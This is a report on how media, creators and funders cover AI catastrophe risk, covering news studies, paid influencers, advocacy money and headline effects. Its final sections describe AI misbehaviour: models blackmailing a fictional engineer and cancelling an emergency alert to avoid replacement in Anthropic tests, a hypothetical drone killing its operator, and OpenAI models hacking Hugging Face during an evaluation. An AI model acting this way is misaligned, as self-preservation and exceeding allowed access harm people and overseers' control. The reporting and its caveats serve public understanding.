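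In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at politics. They analysed 12,385 articles about the negative impacts of AI from 105 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a different scheme of seven categories, with no separate one for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers ordinary unreliability. Between 14 and 21 percent of each country's articles were in that category, but quoting this as the share of coverage about catastrophe would greatly exaggerate it.

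Within this category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with safeguards that users can easily break. This contrast is only suggestive, because it rests on examples rather than a count and right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the nearly 8,000 American articles. The second paper also uses the same news database and covers the same months as the first, so it does not independently confirm that right-leaning outlets write more about extinction.

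Extinction was a minor subject for both right-leaning and left-leaning outlets, and they differed far more over misuse and discrimination. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse of AI most often, in 43.1 percent of their articles, by which some meant that the government would "make AI woke". Left-leaning outlets reported misuse in 36.2 percent of theirs, and some meant the spread of far-right propaganda. On discrimination, some right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported that a facial recognition tool had led to the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman.

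### Why other researchers found alarm

Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from early 2023. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen quotes their finding that the headlines swung between "promising potential" and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". He also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalists' emphasis on extinction diverts attention from present harms. But Nielsen, who was director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, concluded from the wider research that coverage was mostly positive and often repeated the industry's claims uncritically.

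João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a different conclusion about hype after examining AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring idea they call "open-ended technological inevitability", which is that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but nobody knows whether for good or ill. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. This finding is about how journalists present AI, so it is compatible with a low count of extinction stories, since a newspaper could compare AI to the atomic bomb while writing about regulation or an arms race.

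Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure alarm directly in *An Alien in the Newsroom*. They collected 1,682 headlines published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They combined nine features of each headline into an "AI anxiety index". A headline scores higher if, for example, AI is its subject and does something human, if it asks a question or refers to the future, or if it names few real people and places. One of the nine features is whether the headline mentions a danger such as AI escaping human control.

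After the launch, the index rose by 10.6 percent overall, with a 61.4 percent rise in the regional newspapers and a 6.8 percent fall in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed to cover it, since the newspapers whose AI coverage grew fastest also tended to adopt a more anxious tone. However, the regional newspapers started from a lower level, and some supplied few headlines.

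The index is a poor guide to catastrophe coverage. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your next love letter?" would score on several features without describing any threat. The nine features are only loosely related, with a reliability score of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. The index began to fall in both groups of newspapers in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, as catastrophe claims were reaching a much larger public.

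Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they counted. A headline has room for one point, and editors write it to attract readers, while the article may cover several risks and benefits. Researchers who score headlines will therefore find more drama than those who record every subject in the full text. The studies also cover different periods. Vicsek and colleagues studied a quiet year, Roe and Perkins studied months of intense excitement, and Allaham and colleagues averaged over both. Sanguinetti and Palomo's period ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction.

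Article counts can differ greatly from what audiences see, since Coxon's interview on CNN and a rewritten press release about a new chatbot would each count as one item. Suppose that 3 in every 100 articles about AI mention extinction, and that each of these attracts 20 times as many readers as any of the other 97. The extinction stories would then receive 60 of every 157 readings, or 38 percent. The factor of 20 is invented, and the effect of dramatic headlines on clicks is a separate question, but the example shows how a critic who sees extinction everywhere and a researcher who finds it in 3 percent of articles could both be right.

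None of these studies covers September 2026, so they miss what was probably the largest wave of catastrophe coverage so far. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyzes millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI. It was published the month after Coxon resigned, but its data end in 2024. Extinction's share of AI news almost certainly rose in September 2026, but these studies cannot show by how much or whether it stayed high.

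### Who gets quoted

Company insiders had an advantage in the news long before Coxon. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which 33 percent of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60 percent of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Reliance on industry sources seems to have lasted. When the New Protagonist Network examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 for Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, it found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry and only 6 percent for civil society organisations.

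Zai and colleagues studied who puts forward interpretations of AI in the news. They took one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and their coders found such interpretations in 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations in their own words, followed by business with 13.4 percent and scientists with 11.5 percent. Interest groups and ordinary citizens supplied almost none.

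An article's tone is correlated with its choice of sources. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 cited someone from business and 8 cited an activist. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent stressed its benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited nobody with a stake. This does not prove that the sources set the tone, since a reporter who plans a critical article will look for critics. Some journalists who cited only interested parties added criticism of their own.

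Former industry employees appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and 56 percent of those articles stressed AI's drawbacks, which complicates the common complaint that industry sources make coverage too favorable. Many of these drawbacks were immediate harms. One of the former employees was Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired as co-leader of its ethical AI team after disputes about the technology. A newspaper that relies on people from AI companies may therefore carry more of both their promises and their catastrophe claims, though none of these counts separates the two.

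In the eight newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied, politicians and business people were the most euphoric about AI. Members of civil society were more likely to describe it as an apocalyptic threat than as salvation. Since 2023, many of the best-known warnings have come from people in the AI industry, so this pattern may have changed.

Magalhães thinks the narrow choice of voices has political consequences. He argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He says they should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to the way companies develop and introduce AI. Coxon described a similar sense of inevitability among his colleagues at Anthropic. A reader who hears mainly from people inside AI companies may learn that AI could be deadly but hear little from anyone who thinks the public could refuse it.

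## Who makes podcasts and videos about AI catastrophe, and who pays for them?

Former employees of AI companies, science presenters and independent video makers explain AI catastrophe on podcasts, YouTube and TikTok. Some make their living from advertising and others from donations, and since 2025 advocacy groups have also paid popular channels to cover the subject. Wealthy people in the AI industry pay for political advertisements and influencers that oppose strict regulation.

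### From a long interview to a short clip

A two-hour podcast interview gives a guest time to explain how a disaster might happen and how unsure they are about it, but much of the audience leaves before the end. A creator who interviews AI researchers reported, in a comment on Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that viewers of their most popular podcasts watched 12 percent of an episode on average, which would be about 14 minutes of a two-hour interview. YouTube figures exclude people who only listen, and the host of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* told Abramovitch that his audio audience was more engaged.

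People who never play an episode may still see its title or a clip. Anyone who saw only the title of Megyn Kelly's interview with Coxon got the misleading whistleblower label. John Sherman, who worked in television production before he took up AI risk, lost his job running public engagement at the Center for AI Safety because of podcast clips. Transformer reported that the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him telling listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language, so the clips seem to have quoted him correctly. By the time he explained that he had meant the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down, the clips had led his employer to make a public statement, which also became news.

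Cutting long videos into clips is now a business. MrBeast, the YouTuber with the most subscribers, launched a marketplace in October 2025 that pays people $3 for every 1,000 views their clips attract, according to Influence Weekly. Influence Weekly also reports that one agency charges brands as little as 10 cents per 1,000 views, compared with $10 to $25 for ordinary advertising on Meta or Google. Neither company specialises in AI, but anyone paid by the view has a financial reason to pick a guest's most alarming half-minute and none to include the qualification that follows it. It is unclear how often clips of AI interviews omit such qualifications.

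Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who manufactures anxiety over AI, discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time. The researchers had deliberately closed off every legitimate option, and nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. Huxiu criticises headlines and short videos for repeating the percentage without the conditions.

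The maker of an explainer video writes the script, so no guest is there to add a caveat. Drew Spartz runs the YouTube channel Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. His video on the same experiment got 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder". He has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over the world, because he thinks stories reach "the most primal caveman emotion", as he put it in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

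Documentaries also reach many people only through excerpts. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a film about the threat from superhuman AI, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though that is weak evidence of how many people watched the film. It prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might evade human control. Ladish told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to outsiders. When he meets strangers in bars and airports, he now says, "I think we might all die", and they ask him to go on. He can then give his reasons, which someone who scrolls past a clip of the same sentence doesn't hear.

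### What advertising and recommendations reward

Advertising alone rarely covers the cost of an elaborate video. YouTube usually pays creators between $0.50 and $2 per 1,000 views, and TikTok pays a few cents, according to Influence Weekly. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours told Abramovitch that it had spent about $126,000, including staff time, on one video for its channel AI in Context. At $2 per 1,000 views, the video would need 63 million views to earn that back. Long videos can carry more advertisements and earn several times as much, but most channels on the subject still depend on donations. *Cognitive Revolution* is an exception, having taken in roughly $500,000 from sponsors and YouTube over two years, about twice what it spent on production.

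Critics of AI coverage often assume that recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees next, promote frightening videos because they hold attention. But many creators believe that YouTube holds back videos that mention violence, so they bleep out words like "kill". If so, a video about human extinction would be at a disadvantage. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* reports mixed evidence. The AI in Context video did not appear on one of YouTube's promotional leaderboards despite having enough votes, but it drew a large audience and its statistics showed no odd pattern.

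Some public discussion of AI is mostly positive, including on social media. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. TikTok and Reddit users were less likely than professional writers to mention risks. Health is probably a more hopeful subject than AI in general, and the study covered what people published, not what the platforms recommended.

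To find out whether recommendation systems favour videos about catastrophe, researchers would need to know how often a platform recommends them and how often it recommends comparable videos on other subjects. View counts are not enough, because they depend both on what the platform recommends and on what users choose to watch.

### Why the safety movement turned to mass audiences

For about a decade, people who worried about existential risk from AI mostly tried to persuade elites. The Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, and trained people who went on to work in AI companies, think tanks and the US government. Many in the movement avoided publicity because they feared it might set off a race to build the technology they wanted to prevent. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes,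 one of the most common complaints was that it was "too insular", according to Transformer.

The movement's best-known pessimists have also turned to persuading the public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated this as a distraction for years, but its Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and met with Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Andrea Miotti, who founded the British nonprofit ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public and that people now get much of their information from online creators.

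Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes the attempt to build a popular movement. He told Transformer that it would take up causes that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres or child safety laws, and that extinction would drop out of the legislation. On this view, immediate harms would draw attention away from existential risk, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. He also worries that a badly run campaign would waste the movement's expert credibility and the broad support that AI regulation already has.

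Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organise voters will shape the result. Sherman recommends "side roads", starting with worries about children or data centres and arguing from there to the risk of extinction. He and Leicht disagree about whether people who join over data centres will later come to care about loss of control or, as Leicht expects, lose interest once the local data centre is cancelled.

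### Sponsored videos, grants and fellowships

ControlAI, an advocacy group, has drawn far more views by paying established YouTube channels than by posting on its own. Its channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and the part of 2026 that the Inquirer covered. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science channel co-founded by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. One of its collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

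A sponsor on SciShow reaches an audience that Green and his colleagues spent years building. The channel has almost 8.5 million subscribers and Green's personal channel has more than 3 million, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. Other safety advocates have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with over 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

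The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supports smaller creators through its digital media accelerator, which has funded 30 projects since 2025. The accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The institute is best known for its warnings about extinction, but in its most expensive campaign a mother talks about her child's suicide to argue for AI regulation. Huxiu reports that the institute spent $8 million on these advertisements in key American states. Huxiu also found a page on which a public relations firm was recruiting teachers, builders, parents, musicians and veterans to appear in videos for a campaign named Protect What's Human.

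The Frame Fellowship trains people who already have an audience. Its first dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and a woman who used to make videos about novels. For eight weeks, 60 percent of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society. Posts about job losses counted as well as posts about catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work. Her audience is about 70 percent women, and she has followers in East Africa, Britain and the United States. Another organisation, Mox, has advertised a three-month paid fellowship for twenty video makers and calls it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

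There may be other, undeclared deals. The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying agency had offered her a large sum to tell her viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, the agency would not name its client and had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused. She said that others were paying for optimism about AI in the same way and that most creators never disclose such arrangements. Her story fits what is known of the influencer business, but it is one person's account of an unnamed client, and it does not implicate any of the groups above.

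### The money on the other side

People and companies that build advanced AI are funding campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulating it. Some of this money goes to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest super PAC devoted to AI, Leading the Future, opposes regulation that it says would "constrain" innovation. Federal filings show that its $125 million came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Its main opponent, Public First Action, campaigns for safety rules with $40 million from Anthropic.

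| Group | What it wants | Known money | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Fewer limits on AI development | $125 million received | Yes |
| Build American AI | Federal rules in place of state ones | About $50 million in hand, August 2026 | No |
| Public First Action | Safety regulation | $40 million from Anthropic | No |
| ControlAI (US branch) | An international ban on superintelligence | Seeks $50 million a year | No |

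Most of the election money has paid for advertisements that are not about AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a committee that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans. The first praised a candidate in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while the second promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First Action's committees also backed a Democrat and a Republican in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. These advertisements may help decide who writes the laws on AI, but they can hardly change what viewers think about extinction, so the $125 million is not directly comparable to the safety groups' video budgets.

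Build American AI tries to influence public opinion directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, set up to promote the industry's legislative programme. In August 2026 it announced plans to spend millions defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It has also paid influencers. Taylor Lorenz's *Wired* article *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes a first phase in which lifestyle influencers praised American AI and a second that presented Chinese AI as a threat. Huxiu puts the price at $5,000 per post.

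Critics sometimes overstate the corporate funding behind this campaign. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, names three companies as funders. The filings support the claim about Andreessen Horowitz. But OpenAI told *Wired* that it had given neither group any money, and Palantir said the same, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter's feed*. Brockman gave as an individual, though he is OpenAI's president.

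In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger and less visible effort. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links all passed through one tracking address, which he connected to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. He found at least two dozen campaigns on AI, some defending the sale of Nvidia chips to China and others attacking "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. The links are good evidence that the influencers were paid by the same source, and one influencer publicly invited others to sign up with the firm. But the links don't show who the clients were or what each post cost. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project,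 a watchdog that campaigns against some of the same companies.

Safety advocates or their allies have also used cheap, anonymous-looking posts. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) mentions a campaign that paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation.

### What viewers are told

According to Google, YouTube shows a notice at the start of a sponsored video when the creator declares the sponsorship. If the creator doesn't declare it, viewers may see no notice. Labeled posts can also omit the sponsor's name. One influencer in Build American AI's campaign marked her post as an advertisement without saying who had paid for it. Even viewers who learn a group's name may be unable to find out who funds it, because American nonprofits registered as 501(c)(4)s don't have to disclose their donors publicly. Build American AI,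 Public First Action and the US branch of ControlAI are all 501(c)(4)s.

Many creators seem willing to hide payments. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, offered TikTok influencers money to support candidates in the midterm elections, and 35 percent agreed to do so without disclosing it (*Pay to Say*, 2026). The rate could be different for posts about AI. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley argue in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (2026) that paid political posts differ from ordinary advertising because voters may mistake them for spontaneous ones.

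ControlAI's deal with Green was more open, as both have discussed it with the press. Green said he wanted to expose viewers to a range of views on AI, and he pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with Sanders, with critics of AI companies' hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", he wrote, adding that he is a very optimistic person. This is some evidence that the sponsorship did not change his opinion to match ControlAI's, though it may have influenced his choice of subject.

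Green's reputation for independence also suffered that summer over an incident unconnected to the sponsored episode. Fans accused him of reading out a line from a chatbot. *'I'm mortified'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he apologised for "relying too heavily on AI as a research aid" but denied that AI had written the line.

### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch, who helps to distribute grants for the funding platform Manifund, tried in September 2025 to work out which AI safety channels give donors the most for their money. His unit is a minute of viewing, adjusted for quality:

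Adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give total viewing time. The audience weight is higher for viewers who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity is how well the video conveys its message, and alignment is how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that paying YouTube to promote a video, or buying a Super Bowl ad, would give about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar before production costs.

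Estimates of cost-effectiveness depend heavily on the weight given to each audience. Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety, drew about 31.6 million minutes of viewing at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave his audience a weight of 12 because several people said that his videos had led them into the field, and that weight alone raises the figure to about 380. A donor who thinks Miles's viewers are no more important than anyone else's would use the unweighted figure of 32.

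The raw figures were also questionable. The creator who reported the 12 percent viewing share found that Abramovitch had overstated the cost of their short videos threefold and undercounted the minutes by a factor of ten. With the creator's own numbers, the score rose from 18 to 389. They also pointed out that he had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, most of which belonged to other videos on the channel. The podcast itself had about 1 million. They wrote that some podcasts also pay for advertising to raise their view counts, which may be why an episode with 20,000 views has only 50 likes. This creator had an obvious interest in a better ranking, but several of the corrections are easy to check.

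Even perfect viewing data would not measure persuasion. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch, argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Suppose a video costs $100,000 and a million people watch it. If it changes the mind of one viewer in 100, each changed mind costs $10, but if it changes one in 1,000, each costs $100. To find the rate, somebody would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not seen the video.

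ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these persuaded between five and ten parliamentarians to sign the group's campaign statement. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, and most of ControlAI's support in Parliament did not come from these emails. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, nevertheless estimate that $50 million a year would give them a real chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence. Readers discussing the plan in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* noticed a footnote saying that its probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling".

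## What do dramatic titles do to clicks and to understanding?

Drew Spartz told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he put "murder" in the title, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He based the word on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his count the video then got 10 million views. The advocacy groups that pay for such videos might conclude that they should choose the most frightening title the facts allow.

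The video's content probably changed very little when its title did. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, a reference list that seems to preserve the earlier title, places the attempted murder claim 16 seconds into the video. The later title appears to be "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", according to Social Discovery's *Species*. If both records are right, Spartz put a claim from the video's opening in the title, where people would see it before clicking.

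One retitled video cannot prove that the title made the difference. Interest in AI may have grown by the time the new title went up, or YouTube may have started recommending the video for some other reason. Spartz may also have changed the thumbnail. And creators tend to share stories like this when the new title succeeds. To isolate the title's effect, Spartz would have needed to show each title to a random group of viewers over the same few days and compare the share who clicked.

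Journalists' accounts of popular AI stories have similar weaknesses. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites Steve Rose of the *Guardian*, who wrote in 2023 that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. The worst-case headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second". But the articles differed in content as well as headline, so readers may have found disaster the more interesting subject.

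### Do negative headlines get more clicks?

Upworthy, a website famous in the 2010s for headlines that spread on social media, ran thousands of randomised tests. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site randomly assigned each visitor one of the most promising. The story stayed the same, so a difference in clicks could reveal the effect of the wording. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015 and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Those tests recorded about 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks.

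Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of a headline of average length by 2.3 percent in relative terms. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one more negative word means roughly 142 clicks per 10,000 displays instead of 139. Those extra clicks add up for a site with hundreds of millions of displays, but an effect of this size would not make an unpopular headline popular. Spartz's new title might not even count as more negative in such an analysis, because "blackmail" is already a negative word.

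The choice of headline can still matter a lot. In four tests that Robertson and colleagues give as examples, the best headline drew 1.6 to 4.4 times as many clicks as the worst. These headlines differed in many ways at once, including how much they revealed and whether they addressed the reader. So a better title may well have rescued Spartz's video, but the Upworthy results give little reason to think negativity alone did it.

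Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Sadness increased clicks, and anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may affect what people share publicly more than what they read privately. They also found that Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over time, perhaps because the style was no longer new. Titles about the end of the world could lose their appeal in the same way.

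The finding that negative headlines drew more clicks on Upworthy seems solid. *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (Reiss and Roggenkamp, 2025) reproduced it, then used two language models to judge the headlines' tone instead of counting words. With this method, negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer.

Negative wording may not attract more clicks everywhere. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found no average effect of negative wording in headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world, though the effect varied greatly between platforms. Further experiments suggested that the effect depends on what readers want. People looking for credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and were less interested, even when the topic was important. The same language could attract people looking for enjoyment.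 A title with "murder" in it might therefore attract viewers who want a thrilling video and put off those who want to know how dangerous AI is. This is only an inference about AI, because the platforms tested news of all kinds.

### Sharing without reading

Many people pass on a headline without opening the story. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. Users had not clicked on about 75 percent of the links they forwarded. They shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own views.

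Users shared links to false content more than 41 million times without clicking on them. According to Penn State, S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, said people were forwarding things that seemed "on the surface" to agree with their politics. Sundar proposed that platforms add "friction", a small obstacle that makes people pause before they share.

The 75 percent figure describes links on one platform several years ago, and some users may have read the article elsewhere before sharing it. Even so, far more people may see a shared title than read or watch the content it links to. If fear encourages sharing, as Robertson and colleagues suggest, a frightening title could reach a very large audience without attracting many extra readers.

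### What readers remember

Reading the whole story helps less than one might expect. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested true headlines that stressed a minor point. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students read invented news reports, including one that described a slight recent rise in burglaries and a much larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline about the fall, and the other half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up".

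In a quiz afterwards, students who had read the misleading headline scored 46 percent on average, compared with 58 percent for the others, even though all of them had been given the correct information. Ecker and colleagues think that a headline influences how people interpret the text that follows, and that people then struggle to update their memory when the text contradicts their first impression.

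In opinion articles, by contrast, the headline did not affect what students remembered, but it did influence what they concluded. Big Think describes one article that quoted a group of international science academies on the safety of genetically modified food, along with an invented campaigner who opposed them. Some students read it under the headline "GM Foods may Pose Long-term Health Risks" and others under "GM foods are Safe", and their views shifted toward the headline they had read.

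In another experiment, 47 students read made-up crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved. They rated the face of a victim or prosecutor less favourably when the headline and opening paragraph were about the criminal.

These experiments tested small groups of students on invented stories soon after they had read them, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. But Spartz's later title, like the burglary headline, draws attention to a secondary point. The paper was mainly about blackmail and similar misconduct, and the lethal scenario was an extra test. If Ecker and colleagues are right, some viewers who hear the whole explanation will still remember an attempted murder better than the conditions under which it happened.

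*You won't believe it!* found that people judge clickbait headlines to be truer when they have seen them before, though the effect is weaker than for ordinary statements. The results suggest that this is because clickbait sounds implausible, not because people remember that it came from a poor source. Other researchers have tested whether headlines about AI change people's beliefs about the technology.

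### Three AI stories and their headlines

Three widely reported stories about dangerous AI describe very different kinds of evidence: a laboratory simulation, a thought experiment and a real attack on a company's computers.

| | Blackmail and "murder" (2025) | Air Force drone (2023) | Hugging Face breach (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated or real? | Simulated, with invented people | Neither, as nobody ran the test | Real |
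| Possible or observed? | Observed in the simulation | Possible | Observed |
| How often? | Up to 96 percent of runs in one scenario | Never | One breach on this scale, plus other escapes |
| Who set it up? | Anthropic, leaving no harmless way out | An officer, as a hypothetical example | OpenAI, with safeguards loosened |

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, in a document that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4. According to the passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave the model access to emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair.

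Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in hypothetical companies. In a summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic reports that models from all developers turned to "malicious insider behaviors" in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

In the lethal scenario, an accident had trapped an executive who planned to replace the model, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models canceled the alert under some conditions. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario, according to Fortune (2025).

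Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reproduces a transcript of Spartz's video. He announces the attempted murder, then explains within the first minute that Anthropic had staged a "sting operation", so viewers who stay that long learn that it was an experiment. But he says that the researchers "didn't bias the models in any way". He also leaves out Anthropic's remark that the scenario was contrived, and the fact, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic had not seen this kind of behaviour in actual use.

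The unsuccessful title was also misleading, because the AI's blackmail target was an invented employee named Kyle Johnson, not a researcher. Adding the word "murder" made the title more alarming, but the earlier version had already left out that no real person was involved.

Other coverage also obscured the fact that the test was simulated. GB News' *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* called the test a "peculiar incident" and presented Kyle, the invented executive, as a real user. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* mentions simulations in its subtitle and explains them in the text, but its title puts the reader in the executive's place.

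The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), covers the early blackmail test and a similar one on an OpenAI model. Its AI-written summary begins with "Research experiments", but the title omits those words. Someone who scans the titles or counts the entries could mistake a laboratory result for real-world harm.

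### The drone that nobody tested

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy missile sites. The drone earned points for each site, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In Hamilton's story, the drone killed the operator because he kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing him, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

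The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, described this as a simulated test in its online summary. In early June, news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had turned on its operator. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still thought the outcome plausible.

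Headlines without the word "simulated" could lead readers to believe somebody had died, but headlines that included it were also wrong, since there had been no simulation. The false claim of a simulation came from the speech and the society's summary, so a headline writer could not have corrected it without asking the Air Force.

The correction matters because a simulation would have been evidence about how a trained system behaves. A thought experiment can show that a goal might lead to a terrible result, and this one does so clearly, but it provides no evidence that any drone would do this or how often. People who accepted the first version and later saw the correction had to revise a first impression, which Ecker and colleagues say readers find hard.

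### The breach that did happen

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do.

Titles can mislead by being too calm. When OpenAI's models carried out an attack during one of the company's own tests, OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" but titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who saw only the title would not learn that OpenAI's models were the attackers.

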